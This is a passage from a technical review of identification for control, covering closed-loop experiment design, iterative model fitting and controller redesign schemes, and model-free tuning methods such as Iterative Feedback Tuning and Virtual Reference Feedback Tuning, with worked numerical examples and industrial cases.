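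The last two rows have identical input spectra, but the open-loop experiment gives the better estimate of the plant and the closed-loop experiment gives the better controller. With feedback, the errors in b and c are correlated so that they largely cancel in the ratio. At a gain of exactly 0.8, they cancel so well that the accuracy of the estimated gain no longer depends on the strength of the test signal, although the accuracy of b still does. Most of the benefit remains even with the wrong gain of 0.5.

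Gevers and Ljung proved the general version for minimum variance control in 1986, showing that the best experiment is to run the ideal minimum variance controller while collecting the data. Gevers and colleagues call this the first case in which closed-loop identification was shown to be beneficial, but their survey also reports a result from the 1970s in which closed-loop data gave the most accurate parameters for a simple ARX model with a limit on output power.

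### The 1996 theorem

The 1986 result gave no indication of whether a controller merely close to the ideal one was any better than open loop. Hjalmarsson and colleagues answered this question and extended the result to other kinds of control, under the following assumptions:

- The model set contains both the plant and the true noise model, so there is no bias error.
- The engineer uses the direct method on a fixed number of samples N, and designs the controller by certainty equivalence.
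- At each frequency, the controller is a smooth function of G and H at that frequency alone.
- The high-order approximation describes the covariance of the estimates of G and H.

They measure degradation by the mean squared difference between two outputs, one from the loop with the ideal controller and one from the loop with the estimated controller, under the same reference and noise. Let FG and FH be the sensitivities of the controller to errors in G and in H. For a model of order n, the expected squared error of the controller at each frequency is then approximately

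(n/N) · |H0|² · [ |FH|² + (λ0/Φr) · |FG + (FGG0 + FHH0)Cid|² ].

Only the second term depends on the experiment. Setting Cid = 0 gives the open-loop case, with Φr as the input spectrum. The term vanishes if the running controller is

Cid = −FG/(FGG0 + FHH0),

and the remaining error does not depend on the test signal. If this controller does not stabilise the plant, the optimum is the best stabilising one. Open loop is optimal only if the controller does not depend on the plant model at all, which the paper calls "a rather unlikely situation".

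For minimum variance control, the formula gives the ideal controller, (H0 − 1)/G0. The formula also gives the ideal controller for model reference control, in which the designer specifies the closed-loop response and solves for the controller that produces it. It was an open question which other design methods have this property.

If the controller does not use the noise model, then FH = 0 and the bracket reduces to λ0|FG|²|1 + G0Cid|²/Φr. Feedback then helps only by increasing the input power that each unit of test signal produces, because errors in H cannot offset errors in G.

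The formula also shows how close to the best controller the running one has to be. At a given frequency, closed-loop data give a smaller controller error than open-loop data if and only if

|(Cid − Copt)/Copt|² < Φr/Φu,

where Copt is here the best controller to run during the experiment, and Φu is the input spectrum of the open-loop experiment. If the two test signals are equally strong, the running controller can be off by almost 100 per cent and closed loop still wins.

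This tolerance makes a practical scheme possible. The engineer collects a fraction 1 − α of the N samples in open loop, fits a first model, computes the corresponding controller and runs it while collecting the remaining αN samples. The second record then gives the final model. The expected degradation is

- (γ1 + γ2)/N if all the data are open-loop, and
- [γ1 + γ3/((1 − α)N)]/(αN) for the two-stage scheme.

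Here γ1 is the part that no experiment can remove, γ2 is the penalty for working in open loop, and γ3 reflects the error in the controller from the first stage. As N grows, the γ3 term becomes negligible, and the two-stage scheme does better if α exceeds γ1/(γ1 + γ2). In the running example, this threshold is about 0.14 for an open-loop input of variance 0.1 and about 0.61 for one of variance 1, so there is less to gain from a second stage when the open-loop input is strong. The result holds for any test signal in the second stage, even one weaker than the open-loop input, if N is large enough.

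### What the simulation found

Hjalmarsson and colleagues tested the scheme on a second-order ARX system with unit-variance noise. They designed minimum variance controllers from 1,000 samples and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They used white test signals of two strengths, with the same variance in open and closed loop.

| Mean degradation | Test signal variance 1 | Test signal variance 0.1 |
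|---|---|---|
| All data collected with the ideal controller running | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |
| All data collected in open loop | 0.0199 | 0.214 |

The open-loop experiment was 14 times worse with the strong test signal and 74 times worse with the weak one. The two-stage scheme, which does not need the ideal controller, performed almost as well as the ideal experiment for most values of α. In these runs the final fit used all 1,000 samples, more than the theorem assumes.

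The ratios of 14 and 74 overstate the advantage of feedback. According to a footnote, the ideal loop had about 9 and 54 times the input variance of the open-loop experiments, because the controller adds its own activity to the test signal. In a fairer comparison, with the test signal reduced until the input variances match, the improvement is still more than 50 per cent and the output varies considerably less.

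The two-stage scheme can also fail if the open-loop stage is too short, because the first model can be so poor that its controller destabilises the plant. The paper plots the number of unstable runs against α, on axes that extend into the thousands, but computes average performance from the stable runs only. The flat curve of average performance therefore leaves out the most serious failures, which occur when α is large. On a real plant, the damage from one unstable loop could outweigh any benefit from a better model.

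The simulation also shows the limits of the high-order approximation. For minimum variance control, the approximation predicts that the degradation under the ideal controller is n/N times the noise variance, here 0.002, whatever the strength of the test signal. But in the simulation, the degradation doubled when the test signal became ten times weaker.

### When the answer changes

The theorem does not cover the most popular design methods of the time. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimises a weighted sum of output and input power, the controller at one frequency depends on the plant at all frequencies. The same is true of H-infinity control, which limits the worst-case gain over frequency, and of minimum variance control when the plant has no stable inverse. Hjalmarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail in general for all three. Closed-loop data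 may still be better in these cases.

Minimum variance control is unusually favourable to learning under feedback. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive* (2022) compares the regret of adaptive controllers, which is the extra control cost they accumulate over time T because they do not know the plant. For minimum variance control, the best achievable regret grows like log T, and the controller reaches this rate without an added test signal. For most linear quadratic problems, the best rate is √T, and the controller needs an added test signal to reach it. Results about minimum variance control are therefore a poor guide to how much an engineer can learn from ordinary operation under other controllers.

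Mårtensson, Rojas and Hjalmarsson (2009), in *Finite Model Order Optimal Input Design for Minimum Variance Control*, also dropped the high-order approximation and derived exact large-sample bounds for models of finite order. No experiment can reduce the expected degradation below the noise variance times nH/N, where nH is the number of parameters that appear only in the noise model, because the input does not affect how accurately the data determine them. Running the minimum variance controller during the experiment keeps the degradation below the noise variance times n/N, where n is the total number of parameters. For ARMAX models, which extend ARX models with a moving average C(z) of the noise, this controller reaches the lower bound if the order of C is at least that of A and C − A is a polynomial multiple of B. The running example satisfies both conditions, and its 0.0010 is the lower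 bound for one noise parameter and 1,000 samples. When these conditions do not hold, the minimum variance controller may not be the best one to run during the experiment.

These bounds leave out limits on the signals, which can change whether an open-loop or closed-loop experiment is better. *Choosing Between Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Linear System Identification* (Agüero and Goodwin, 2007) showed, without the high-order approximation, that open-loop experiments are optimal for a broad class of systems when the input is limited, and closed-loop experiments when the output power is limited. The survey by Gevers and colleagues reports similar results from the 1970s for criteria based on parameter accuracy.

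The rule for limited input power makes sense for the plant model. When the plant and the noise have separate parameters, an open-loop input with the same spectrum as the closed-loop input gives at least as much information about the plant, as the last two rows of the table show. Mårtensson and colleagues also claim that the open-loop result covers the cost used in minimum variance design, but the running example is a counterexample. It has separate parameters for the plant and the noise, yet at an input variance of 0.92 the closed loop reaches the lower bound on degradation, and no open-loop input of finite power does. The rule is therefore safe for costs that depend only on the plant model, but not for every cost that also involves the noise model.

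The case for feedback is simpler when the output power is limited, because the controller reduces the variance the disturbance contributes and so leaves more of the allowed variance for the test signal. If the output variance in the example must stay below 1.7, the disturbance alone contributes 1.64 in open loop, which leaves 0.06 for the test signal. With the minimum variance controller running, the disturbance contributes 1, which leaves 0.7. If the limit is 1.5, no open-loop experiment can meet it, because the disturbance alone exceeds it.

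## Alternating between model fitting and controller redesign

The two-stage scheme in the previous section redesigns the controller once and then fits a final model to data from the new loop. An engineer can keep going: the final model gives another controller, which gives better data for another model. In the early 1990s several groups built such schemes for restricted-complexity models. All of them repeat the same steps:

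1. Run the current controller on the plant with a test signal, and record input and output.
2. Fit a model to the record, with a prefilter computed from the current model and controller.
3. Design a new controller from the new model.
4. Check that the new controller is likely to stabilise the plant.
5. Connect it and return to step 1.

### Why fitting and design stay separate steps

Gevers (2001), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, explains the need for alternation with model reference control. The engineer specifies the sensitivity function S of the designed loop and solves 1/(1 + ĜC) = S for the controller C. Let y be the output of the achieved loop and ŷ the output of the designed loop, both without noise in the reference r. Because u = C(r − y),

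y − Ĝu = (1 + ĜC)y − ĜCr.

Multiplying by S turns the right-hand side into y − ŷ, so

y − ŷ = S(y − Ĝu).

The left side is the control error, which the engineer cares about. The right side is an ordinary prediction error with prefilter S and the noise model fixed at 1. A closed-loop fit with this prefilter would therefore seem to minimise the control error directly.

The circular dependence between model and controller prevents this. Changing the model parameters θ changes the controller and therefore the data, so the error is S[y(θ) − G(θ)u(θ)]. Identification software adjusts θ only in G(θ), because it treats the recorded u and y as fixed. The iterative schemes still fit θ this way, using data from the previous round's controller, then update the controller and collect new data.

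Zang and colleagues describe an ideal scheme in which the cost can never rise, because both steps minimise the same worst-case criterion, one over models with the controller fixed and the other over controllers with the model fixed. But the fitting step requires the exact model error at every frequency, which amounts to knowing the plant. Their practical scheme uses least squares for the fit and LQG for the design, and they don't guarantee that the achieved cost will fall.

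### Three schemes

The best-known schemes differ mainly in how they set the performance demanded of the next controller. In the scheme of Zang, Bitmead and Gevers, the engineer sets the weights in the LQG cost once. After each fit, the engineer runs the plant without a test signal, simulates the model under the same controller, and compares the two output spectra. The square root of the ratio of the plant's spectrum to the model's becomes a frequency weight F in the next LQG design. Where the plant's output has more power than the simulated output, F exceeds 1 and the next controller is designed to suppress that power more strongly. Because the design accounts for this measured mismatch, the scheme does not rely on certainty equivalence.

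Zang and colleagues acknowledge the danger that the weight F can push the controller towards high gain at the frequencies where the model is worst, because F departs most from 1 there. They rely on the fitting step and a stability test to prevent this.

*Iterative Identification and Control Design for Robust Performance* (Lee, 1994) compares Schrama's scheme with the others. In Schrama's scheme, the engineer decides how much performance to demand by choosing a scale factor α, which multiplies the model Ĝ during the design. The loop's bandwidth lies roughly where the gain of αĜ falls to 1. The controller minimises the largest gain, over all frequencies, of a two-by-two matrix of closed-loop responses. The fit should minimise the worst-case difference between the plant's matrix and the model's, but the scheme uses a mean-square fit because no practical worst-case method exists. For each α,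 Schrama alternates between fitting and design until neither changes much. The engineer starts with a small α and raises it as the model improves.

The windsurfer scheme also starts cautiously. Brian Anderson and Robert Kosut proposed it in 1991, comparing it to a person learning to windsurf, who begins with gentle corrections over a narrow range of frequencies and widens the range with experience. Lee, working with Anderson, Kosut and Iven Mareels, turned it into an algorithm. The controller inverts the invertible part of the model and adds a low-pass filter, so one parameter sets the bandwidth of the designed loop. The engineer raises this parameter in small steps and refits the model only when the real step response starts to differ from the designed one.

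| | Zang, Bitmead and Gevers | Schrama | Windsurfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control design | LQG | Worst-case gain over frequency | Model inverse with low-pass filter |
| Demand for performance | Fixed cost, reweighted from data | Engineer raises α | Engineer raises bandwidth |
| Rhythm | One fit per round, then a reweighted design | Several fits for each α | Several designs for each fit |

In one of Lee's simulations, the plant is 9/((s + 1)(s² + 0.06s + 9)). Its static gain is 1, but its gain reaches about 16 at a sharp resonance at 3 rad/s. The initial model, 0.8/(s + 1.2), has a static gain of 0.67 and no resonance. The real step response is smooth at a designed bandwidth of 0.1 rad/s but oscillates at 0.5 rad/s. Based on the transfer functions, the loop would become unstable at a designed bandwidth of about 0.65 rad/s.

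At a bandwidth of 0.5 rad/s, Lee adds five small sine waves to the reference and refits the model. The new third-order model has a static gain of 1.05 and includes the resonance. A controller designed from it for the same bandwidth removes the oscillation, and Lee then raises the bandwidth to 2 rad/s without refitting.

Lee's analysis also explains why the scheme refits only after the loop's performance has visibly deteriorated. Until then, noise hides the small difference between the achieved and designed responses, so the data contain little information about the remaining model error. Lee argues that raising the bandwidth gradually will reveal the deterioration before the loop loses stability. In the example it does, but late, since Lee refits at three quarters of the bandwidth that destabilises the plant.

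Refitting also becomes harder as the loop improves. The correction left to identify gets smaller and more complicated, so finding it takes stronger test signals and longer records. Lee compares this to a skilled windsurfer, who needs long practice in extreme conditions to improve further.

### A better controller from a worse model

Schrama found that the models behind his best controllers often described the plant poorly in open loop. In Lee's simulations, the models usually moved closer to the plant as the controller improved. Lee does not resolve the disagreement, since the plants were different. The main example of Zang and colleagues agrees with Schrama's finding, and its numerical results suggest a possible reason.

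The plant is stable and fifth-order, with one sample of delay and a zero outside the unit circle, which limits what feedback can achieve. The disturbance is strongest at high frequencies. The model is third-order, and its noise model is fixed at 1, so the design assumes white noise of unit variance. Each round uses 2,048 samples and a white test signal of variance 9. The cost is the average of y² + 0.1u².

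Round 0 in the table is the controller designed from an open-loop model. The designed cost is the cost predicted by the model. The last column is the fitting criterion, which is the mean-square difference between the signals of the two loops, with the same weight on u.

| Round | Achieved cost | Designed cost | Difference between loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.74 | 1.21 | 12.60 |
| 1 | 9.54 | 1.39 | 10.54 |
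| 2 | 8.55 | 1.43 | 9.61 |
| 3 | 7.77 | 1.30 | 8.79 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 1.30 | 8.16 |
| 5 | 6.94 | 1.15 | 7.88 |
| 6 | 6.86 | 1.20 | 7.86 |

Zang and colleagues give 6.38 as the cost of the best controller designed from the true plant and noise. Six rounds therefore remove about nine tenths of the excess over that cost, and the first three account for four fifths of the improvement. The designed cost is no guide to this improvement, because it starts at about a tenth of the achieved cost and hardly changes while the achieved cost falls by 42 per cent.

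The fixed noise model explains most of the initial gap. The noise filter in the example gives the disturbance a variance of about 6.4, not 1, and puts most of that power near the highest frequency the samples can represent, where the first controller multiplies disturbances by 1.44. The plant model is not the cause, because it predicts a similar factor of 1.37. But a design that assumes white noise gives no extra weight to amplification in that narrow band.

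The later rounds improve the controller but make the model less accurate. At the highest frequency, the true plant has a gain of 0.70, the open-loop model 0.62, and the sixth model about 5.5, roughly eight times the true value. Yet the sixth controller multiplies disturbances there by only 0.72. No round corrects the noise model, so the plant model and the weight F have to make up for its error. Zang and colleagues also attribute the plant model's drift to this error, and say they held the noise model fixed only for simplicity. Estimating it from the first record would have been a more direct remedy.

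The improvement is also less impressive than the drop from 11.74 suggests, because with no controller the cost would be the variance of the disturbance, about 6.4. The first controller was much worse than using none, and six rounds brought the cost back to roughly that 6.4. The simulation is good evidence that the scheme can repair a bad controller, but weaker evidence that it can improve a good one.

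### Use in industry

According to Gevers, the first industrial applications appeared within months of the theory. Plants already produced closed-loop data in large quantities.

The best-documented case is an Australian-designed controller for a sugar cane crushing mill. *Introduction to the Sugar Cane Crushing Mill*, a set of lecture slides, describes the mill as having two inputs and two outputs and as one of five that crush the same cane in sequence. The operators want to extract as much juice as possible, and they use average torque to measure extraction because they can read it in real time. Because the cane's properties vary widely, Partanen (1994) first designed a fixed robust LQG controller in *Crushing Mill Control for Sugar-Cane*.

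*Iterative modeling & control design*, slides from the same 2004 course in Vancouver, lists the iterative sequence:

- The engineers fitted a first model to data recorded under the existing PID controller (the standard industrial type).
- They designed an LQG controller from it. They had expected a much lower variance than they measured.
- They adjusted the controller twice with new frequency weights, keeping the same model.
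- They fitted a second model to data from the adjusted loop.
- They designed another LQG controller, adjusted it once, and stopped.

The whole process used two models and five model-based controllers. According to the slides, modelling is expensive, so it is worth designing several controllers from each model. *The Application of an Iterative Identification and Controller-Design to a Sugar-Cane Crushing* (Partanen and Bitmead, 1995) reports that a modified version of the scheme improved the mill's performance.

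Other applications include a flexible robot arm and a wafer stage, the table that positions silicon wafers during chip manufacture. The wafer stage was the main application in Raymond de Callafon's 1998 Delft thesis. Gevers also reports large variance reductions at the chemical company Solvay, but these came from gradient-based controller tuning without a plant model, so they are not evidence for or against refitting.

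Zang and colleagues say that in many examples and real applications, two or three rounds gave a significant improvement and later rounds added little. Gevers reports the same pattern across the field, and adds that schemes that diverged typically did so only after the engineer had continued past these first rounds.

### Why the scheme can settle in the wrong place

Write V(θ, η) for the mean-square control error when the model has parameters θ and the data come from a controller designed with parameters η. The cost that matters is J(θ) = V(θ, θ), because the engineer always installs the controller that belongs to the latest model. At a minimum of J, the derivatives with respect to both arguments must add up to zero:

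∂V/∂θ + ∂V/∂η = 0 at η = θ.

The fitting step holds η fixed, so it stops where ∂V/∂θ alone is zero. If the scheme converges, its limit satisfies this condition but need not satisfy the other condition. In *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995) showed that with a restricted-complexity model the schemes need not converge even to a local minimum of the design objective. Gevers, summarising their result for model reference control, says that in general the schemes do not converge to one.

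A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the plant is y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) and the model is y(t) = b·u(t−1), with no noise and unlimited data. The reference r(t) is white with variance 1, and the engineer wants the output to repeat it one sample later. The controller that achieves this for the model is u(t) = u(t−1) + (r(t) − y(t))/b, so a smaller b makes the controller more aggressive.

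With the correct prefilter, the closed-loop fit gives b = 1 + 0.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between successive tracking errors r − y. In this loop ρ equals −1/(4b), with b taken from the previous round. The whole scheme then reduces to

new b = 1 − 1/(8 · old b).

An open-loop experiment with a white input gives b = 1. The value then goes to 0.875 and 0.857, and converges to 0.854. The table also shows a slower design, whose designed loop has its pole at 0.8 and so closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each sample. The cost is the mean-square difference between achieved and designed outputs.

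| | Fast design | Slow design |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop model, b = 1 | 0.667 | 0.0165 |
| After one refit | 0.981 | 0.0065 |
| Where the scheme settles | 1.071 (b = 0.85) | 0.0062 (b = 1.32) |
| Lowest cost for any b | 0.465 (b = 1.43) | 0.0056 (b = 1.44) |

The slow design behaves as the practitioners describe. The first refit removes most of the cost, later ones add little, and the final cost is about a tenth above the minimum. With the fast design, every round makes the loop worse. The final cost is more than twice the minimum and exceeds 1, the cost of never moving the input. Starting from the best value, b = 1.43, does not help, because a single refit moves b to 0.91 and nearly doubles the cost.

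Each of these fits is correct for the data it uses. With the controller for b = 1 running, changing the model to b = 0.875 lowers the fitting error from 0.667 to 0.625. The redesign causes the harm, because the new controller is more aggressive and the system then produces different data from those used in the fit.

The problem disappears when the model can do everything the design requires. If the plant had no second coefficient, the scheme would reach b = 1 and a cost of zero. Both derivatives of V contain the control error as a factor, so both are zero when that error is zero. This agrees with Hjalmarsson and colleagues, who found that without noise the schemes are essentially equivalent to optimising the controller directly when the achieved response matches the desired one perfectly.

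A scheme can also move away from a fixed point, where another round would leave the model and controller unchanged. Karl Johan Åström and J. Nilsson studied a simpler scheme that places the poles of the designed loop, and found both stable and unstable fixed points. Near a stable one, each round shrinks the remaining deviation, by about sixfold for the fast design in the example. Near an unstable one, the deviation grows each round, so an engineer could see good results for several rounds before the model and controller drift away.

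### What happens when the updates never stop

Adaptive control is the limiting case, because it updates the controller continuously. Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT published the standard example of its failure in the early 1980s. Their plant is

G0 = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)],

a slow lag followed by fast, well-damped dynamics that the designer ignores. The controller is u = k₁r − k₂y. The adaptive law raises or lowers the two gains continuously so that the output follows a reference model, 3/(s + 3). With e the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's output, the law is

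dk₁/dt = −e·r and dk₂/dt = e·y.

If the plant really were first-order, e would provably go to zero and no positive k₂ could destabilise the loop. With the fast dynamics included, the loop becomes unstable once k₂ exceeds about 17.

In one of the simulations the reference is constant at 2, and a small sine wave of amplitude 0.5 and frequency 16.1 rad/s disturbs the output. The gains start near k₁ = 1.14 and k₂ = 0.65, and the output soon settles close to 2. But a constant reference determines only one relation between the gains, 2k₁ = 1 + 2k₂, so they can rise together without changing the average output. The disturbance makes them rise because it appears in both e and y, and the product e·y therefore contains the square of a sine wave, which has a positive average. By a rough calculation, this drift brings k₂ to its stability limit after about 80 seconds, and the output then grows without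 bound.

Lee sees the batch schemes as a way to avoid such behaviour. Because the controller stays fixed during each experiment, the loop is linear while the data come in, and ordinary identification theory applies. Lee also cites Shimkin and Feuer (1988), who proved convergence for several adaptive schemes by updating the controller only at the end of each block of data. Batch updating does not remove the underlying difficulty, though. In the small example, the fast design gets steadily worse even though each update is sensible, as with Rohrs's adaptive controller.

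### Stopping early and testing first

Zang and colleagues knew their scheme could diverge and had seen it do so in other simulations. They advise engineers to use it to get the benefit of one controller designed from closed-loop data, and to stop after very few rounds.

They also test each new controller before connecting it. They fit a high-order model (30th-order in the example) of the response from the test signal to the plant input, using data from the running loop. They combine this with the plant model Ĝ to estimate |(G0 − Ĝ)CŜ| for the new controller, which must stay below 1 at every frequency. If the new controller fails the test, they keep the old one and refit the plant model with a prefilter chosen for stability. The test is conservative, and in their experience a small violation at a few frequencies usually does no harm. They warn that a weak test signal often leads to stability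 problems, while a signal that is too strong and poorly matched to the noise spectrum reduces the achieved performance.

These precautions would not have helped with the fast design. Its stability quantity peaks at 0.71 after the first refit and at 0.76 where the scheme settles, so every controller passes the stability test, but the first round already makes performance worse. The engineer would also have to measure the achieved cost after every change and return to the old controller if the cost has risen. Gevers also recommends small changes between successive controllers, and researchers later used distances between systems to test whether a step is safe.

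*Using Local and Global Information in Identification for Control* (Jansson and Hjalmarsson, 2002) corrected the fitting step by including the sensitivity of the closed loop to the model parameters, which is lost when the controller is held fixed during fitting. The method has the same stationary points as the control criterion, and it converges locally if its approximation of the second derivatives is accurate enough. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers had already drawn a more radical conclusion from their analysis, that an engineer who wants to minimise the achieved cost over the controller's parameters can estimate the gradient of that cost from experiments on the plant, without a model.

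## Tuning the controller from data without a plant model

Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers presented their gradient method in 1994 and later named it Iterative Feedback Tuning (IFT). The engineer fixes a controller structure, such as an industrial PID controller, and adjusts its few parameters ρ in steps that lower the achieved cost. Engineers had wanted to tune controllers this way for decades, but the gradient of the cost depends on the plant and the disturbance, which are both unknown.

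### A gradient from a second experiment

Let the controller be u = C(r − y), let yd be the output the engineer wants, and let the cost J be the mean square of y − yd. (Applications often add a penalty on u.) The slope of the cost is

∂J/∂ρ = 2E[(y − yd) · ∂y/∂ρ],

so the unknown part is ∂y/∂ρ, the change in the output for a small change in a parameter. The output is y = T0r + S0v, where T0 = 1 − S0 is the achieved loop. Differentiating it gives (C′/C)·T0·S0(r − v), where C′ is the derivative of C with respect to ρ. Since S0(r − v) equals the tracking error r − y,

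∂y/∂ρ = (C′/C) · T0(r − y).

The last factor is the real loop's output when its reference is r − y, so the engineer can measure it with two experiments. The first is an ordinary run, which gives the output y₁. The second uses the recorded error r − y₁ as the reference and gives the output y₂. Filtering y₂ through the known filter C′/C gives an estimate of ∂y/∂ρ. Older adaptive schemes used the designer's target response here instead of T0.

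The disturbance v₂ during the second run adds an error, (C′/C)S0v₂, to the estimate. This error has zero mean and is independent of the first run, so its product with y₁ − yd averages to zero and the estimated slope is unbiased. A controller that filters r and y differently needs a third experiment with the ordinary reference. Reusing the first run instead would correlate the error in the estimate with y₁ − yd and bias the slope.

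In the fast design of the previous section, where alternating between fitting and redesign made the loop steadily worse, C is proportional to 1/b, so C′/C is −1/b. At b = 1 the slope of the cost is −1.56, so increasing b lowers the cost, whereas refitting the model had decreased b. With small steps, IFT would reach the value of b with the lowest cost.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) give the exact conditions under which the parameters converge to a stationary point of the cost, meaning a point where its slope is zero:

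- The disturbances are bounded, have zero mean and the same variance and correlations in every experiment, and are independent between experiments.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- Every controller along the way keeps the loop stable, with its poles a fixed distance inside the stability limit.

The theorem's only requirement on the plant is that it is linear and time-invariant, and the controller can be as simple as the engineer likes. The earlier alternating schemes had no comparable result. But the stability condition must hold for the whole sequence of controllers, and the algorithm does not enforce it.

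IFT may also converge to a poor stationary point. Gevers gives the example of tuning a PID controller for the lightly damped plant 1/(s² + 0.1s + 1), starting from a very sluggish setting. IFT converged to an unsatisfactory response, which he attributes to the starting values. He then repeated the tuning from the same values but ignored the tracking error during the first 80 seconds after each reference step, shortening that window by 20 seconds per iteration until it lasted 20 seconds. This gave a far better response.

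A poorly weighted cost function can also cause problems. Engineers usually build an integrator into a controller to remove steady errors. Hjalmarsson and colleagues warn that if the cost function gives too little weight to low frequencies, the tuning may place a controller zero close to 1, where it nearly cancels the integrator. Which side of 1 the zero falls on then depends on noise, and if it falls on the wrong side, the controller's static gain has the wrong sign and the loop is unstable.

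### Results on industrial loops

Solvay's controller tuning, mentioned in the previous section, used IFT on PID loops where the company could not switch off the controller for a test. The best-documented loop regulates the temperature of a tray in a distillation column. The reference was constant, so the tuning relied on ordinary disturbances, without an added test signal. The engineers sampled every 15 seconds for five hours and predicted the value of the control criterion for each new controller before connecting it.

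| Controller | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | – | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Hjalmarsson and colleagues attribute the bad result in the second row to an abnormal disturbance. After six iterations, the control error was 70 per cent smaller. Across Solvay's loops, the variance fell by between 25 and 87 per cent in two to six iterations. These are large improvements, but the original controller gain in the distillation column was too low, and the paper describes basic process loops as often very badly tuned. Solvay also kept the step size constant, which the convergence theorem does not allow, so the theorem does not explain the results.

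With a constant reference, each iteration of the method needs two experiments on the plant, so six iterations take about 60 hours if each experiment lasts five hours. In flexible mechanical systems, the noisy reference in the second experiment has caused excessive vibration. One remedy is to compute the first few gradients from an identified model of the closed loop.

### One batch and a virtual reference

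Campi, Lecchini and Savaresi published Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT) in 2002. It needs a single record of the plant's inputs and outputs, collected with or without a controller running. The engineer chooses a target transfer function M for the closed loop and computes the reference that would have produced the recorded output if the loop had behaved like M. The ideal controller would have turned the error between this virtual reference and the recorded output into the recorded input, so the engineer fits a controller that maps this error to that input.

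In this example, the plant is y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + u(t−1) and the target is M = 0.2/(z − 0.8), which means y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + 0.2r(t). The virtual reference is therefore r(t) = 5y(t+1) − 4y(t). A single input pulse gives the following record.

| t | u | y | Virtual reference | Virtual error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | – | 0.25 | – | – |

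Now fit the controller u(t) = u(t−1) + αe(t) + βe(t−1). The first row gives 1 = 5α, so α = 0.2. The second gives −1 = −2.5α + 5β, so β = −0.1. The third, 0 = −1.25α − 2.5β, holds as well. The resulting controller,

u(t) = u(t−1) + 0.2e(t) − 0.1e(t−1),

turns the real loop into exactly M, and the engineer never wrote down the plant. For any controller that is linear in its parameters, including PID, the fit is ordinary least squares with a single global minimum. MathWorks now includes VRFT in its control design software.

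If the structure does not contain the ideal controller C\*, the data need a prefilter, for the same reason as in model fitting. The fitting error is

Ce − u = (C − C\*) · [(1 − M)/M] · G0u,

while the gap between the achieved loop and the target is

(C − C\*) · G0 · S0 · (1 − M).

The second formula is the earlier identity for the gap between two loops, with the error now in the controller instead of the model. For a white reference, the two criteria agree if the engineer filters the data with |L|² = |M|²|S0|²/Φu. Since S0 is unknown, VRFT replaces it with 1 − M, the known sensitivity function of the target. Carè, Torricelli and colleagues, in *A Toolbox for Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT)*, recall the resulting guarantee that the filtered criterion approximates the control cost near the perfect controller.

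Suppose the engineer in the example allows only an integral controller, u(t) = u(t−1) + ke(t). Without the filter, the fit gives k = 0.15, and the mean-square gap to the target is 39 per cent above the lowest possible. Adding the filter changes k to 0.116 and reduces the excess to 0.2 per cent.

The guarantee is only local, though, and does not cover the fast design from the previous section, because that design's controller structure cannot come close to the target.

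| Method | b | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating fitting and redesign | 0.85 | 1.071 |
| VRFT, filtered | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| VRFT, unfiltered | 1.25 | 0.483 |
| IFT | 1.43 | 0.465 |

The VRFT rows assume a white input, no noise and unlimited data. The filter does harm here because 1 − M is a poor substitute for the real sensitivity function. IFT does best because it uses measurements from the loop it is changing, but it needs new experiments at every step. Campi and Savaresi (2006), in *Direct Nonlinear Control Design*, point out that VRFT avoids these repeated experiments, and they extend it to nonlinear plants.

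### Deploying a controller without a model to test it on

A model lets the engineer simulate a new controller before connecting it. Without one, a fit can look successful even though the resulting controller destabilises the plant. Suppose the plant is y(t) = u(t−2), a pure delay of two samples, and the engineer again wants the output to repeat the reference after one sample, which no controller can achieve. Filtered VRFT with an integral controller and a white input returns k = −0.5, because the fit compares each change in the input with the change one sample earlier, and successive changes in white noise have a correlation of −0.5. The fitting error is a quarter lower than with no controller, but the closed loop has a pole at 1.37 and diverges. Fitting a plant model to the same data would have shown the delay.

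*Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning in Restricted Complexity Controller Design* also concludes that simple controllers on plants with zeros outside the unit circle may miss the specification or even be unstable, so the engineer should test them before any experiment.

IFT changes the controller gradually, which offers some protection against instability. Hjalmarsson and colleagues recommend comparing the frequency response of each new controller with that of the last one, and taking a smaller step if the difference looks too large. This relies on the engineer's judgement and gives no stability margin. The lecture slides *Iterative modeling & control design* note that guarantees for such steps would help, and that the cost alone is not enough.

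Limits on signals are even harder to handle, because both methods can penalise large inputs on average but neither can guarantee that a valve will stay within its range or a temperature below its limit. The tuned controller is also specific to one objective. For a new target, VRFT can refit the controller to the existing data, while IFT needs new experiments.

### Comparisons with model-based tuning

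Lequin, Gevers and colleagues (2002), in *Iterative Feedback Tuning of PID parameters*, compared IFT with three standard tuning rules on four simulated plants. The controller had to reach a new reference value quickly and without much overshoot. IFT was at least as good as the other methods on every plant, and often much better. Internal model control (IMC), which fits a gain, a time constant and a delay to a step response and computes the PID settings from them, came closest. The first two plants had exactly this form, and IMC performed about as well as IFT on both. On the third, an eighth-order lag, IFT settled faster. On the fourth, IFT gave by far the best response, but at first with much larger inputs. A small penalty on the input fixed this.

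With noise added to the first plant, IFT clearly beat IMC. The comparison was uneven, because IFT retuned its controller under the noise (its gain fell from 3.7 to 2.7) while IMC kept the settings that Lequin and colleagues had chosen for a noise-free plant. They also developed IFT, and they acknowledge that a richer model might have improved IMC on the fourth plant. The study therefore shows that IFT beats tuning from a crude model, but it provides little evidence about how IFT compares with tuning from a carefully built one.

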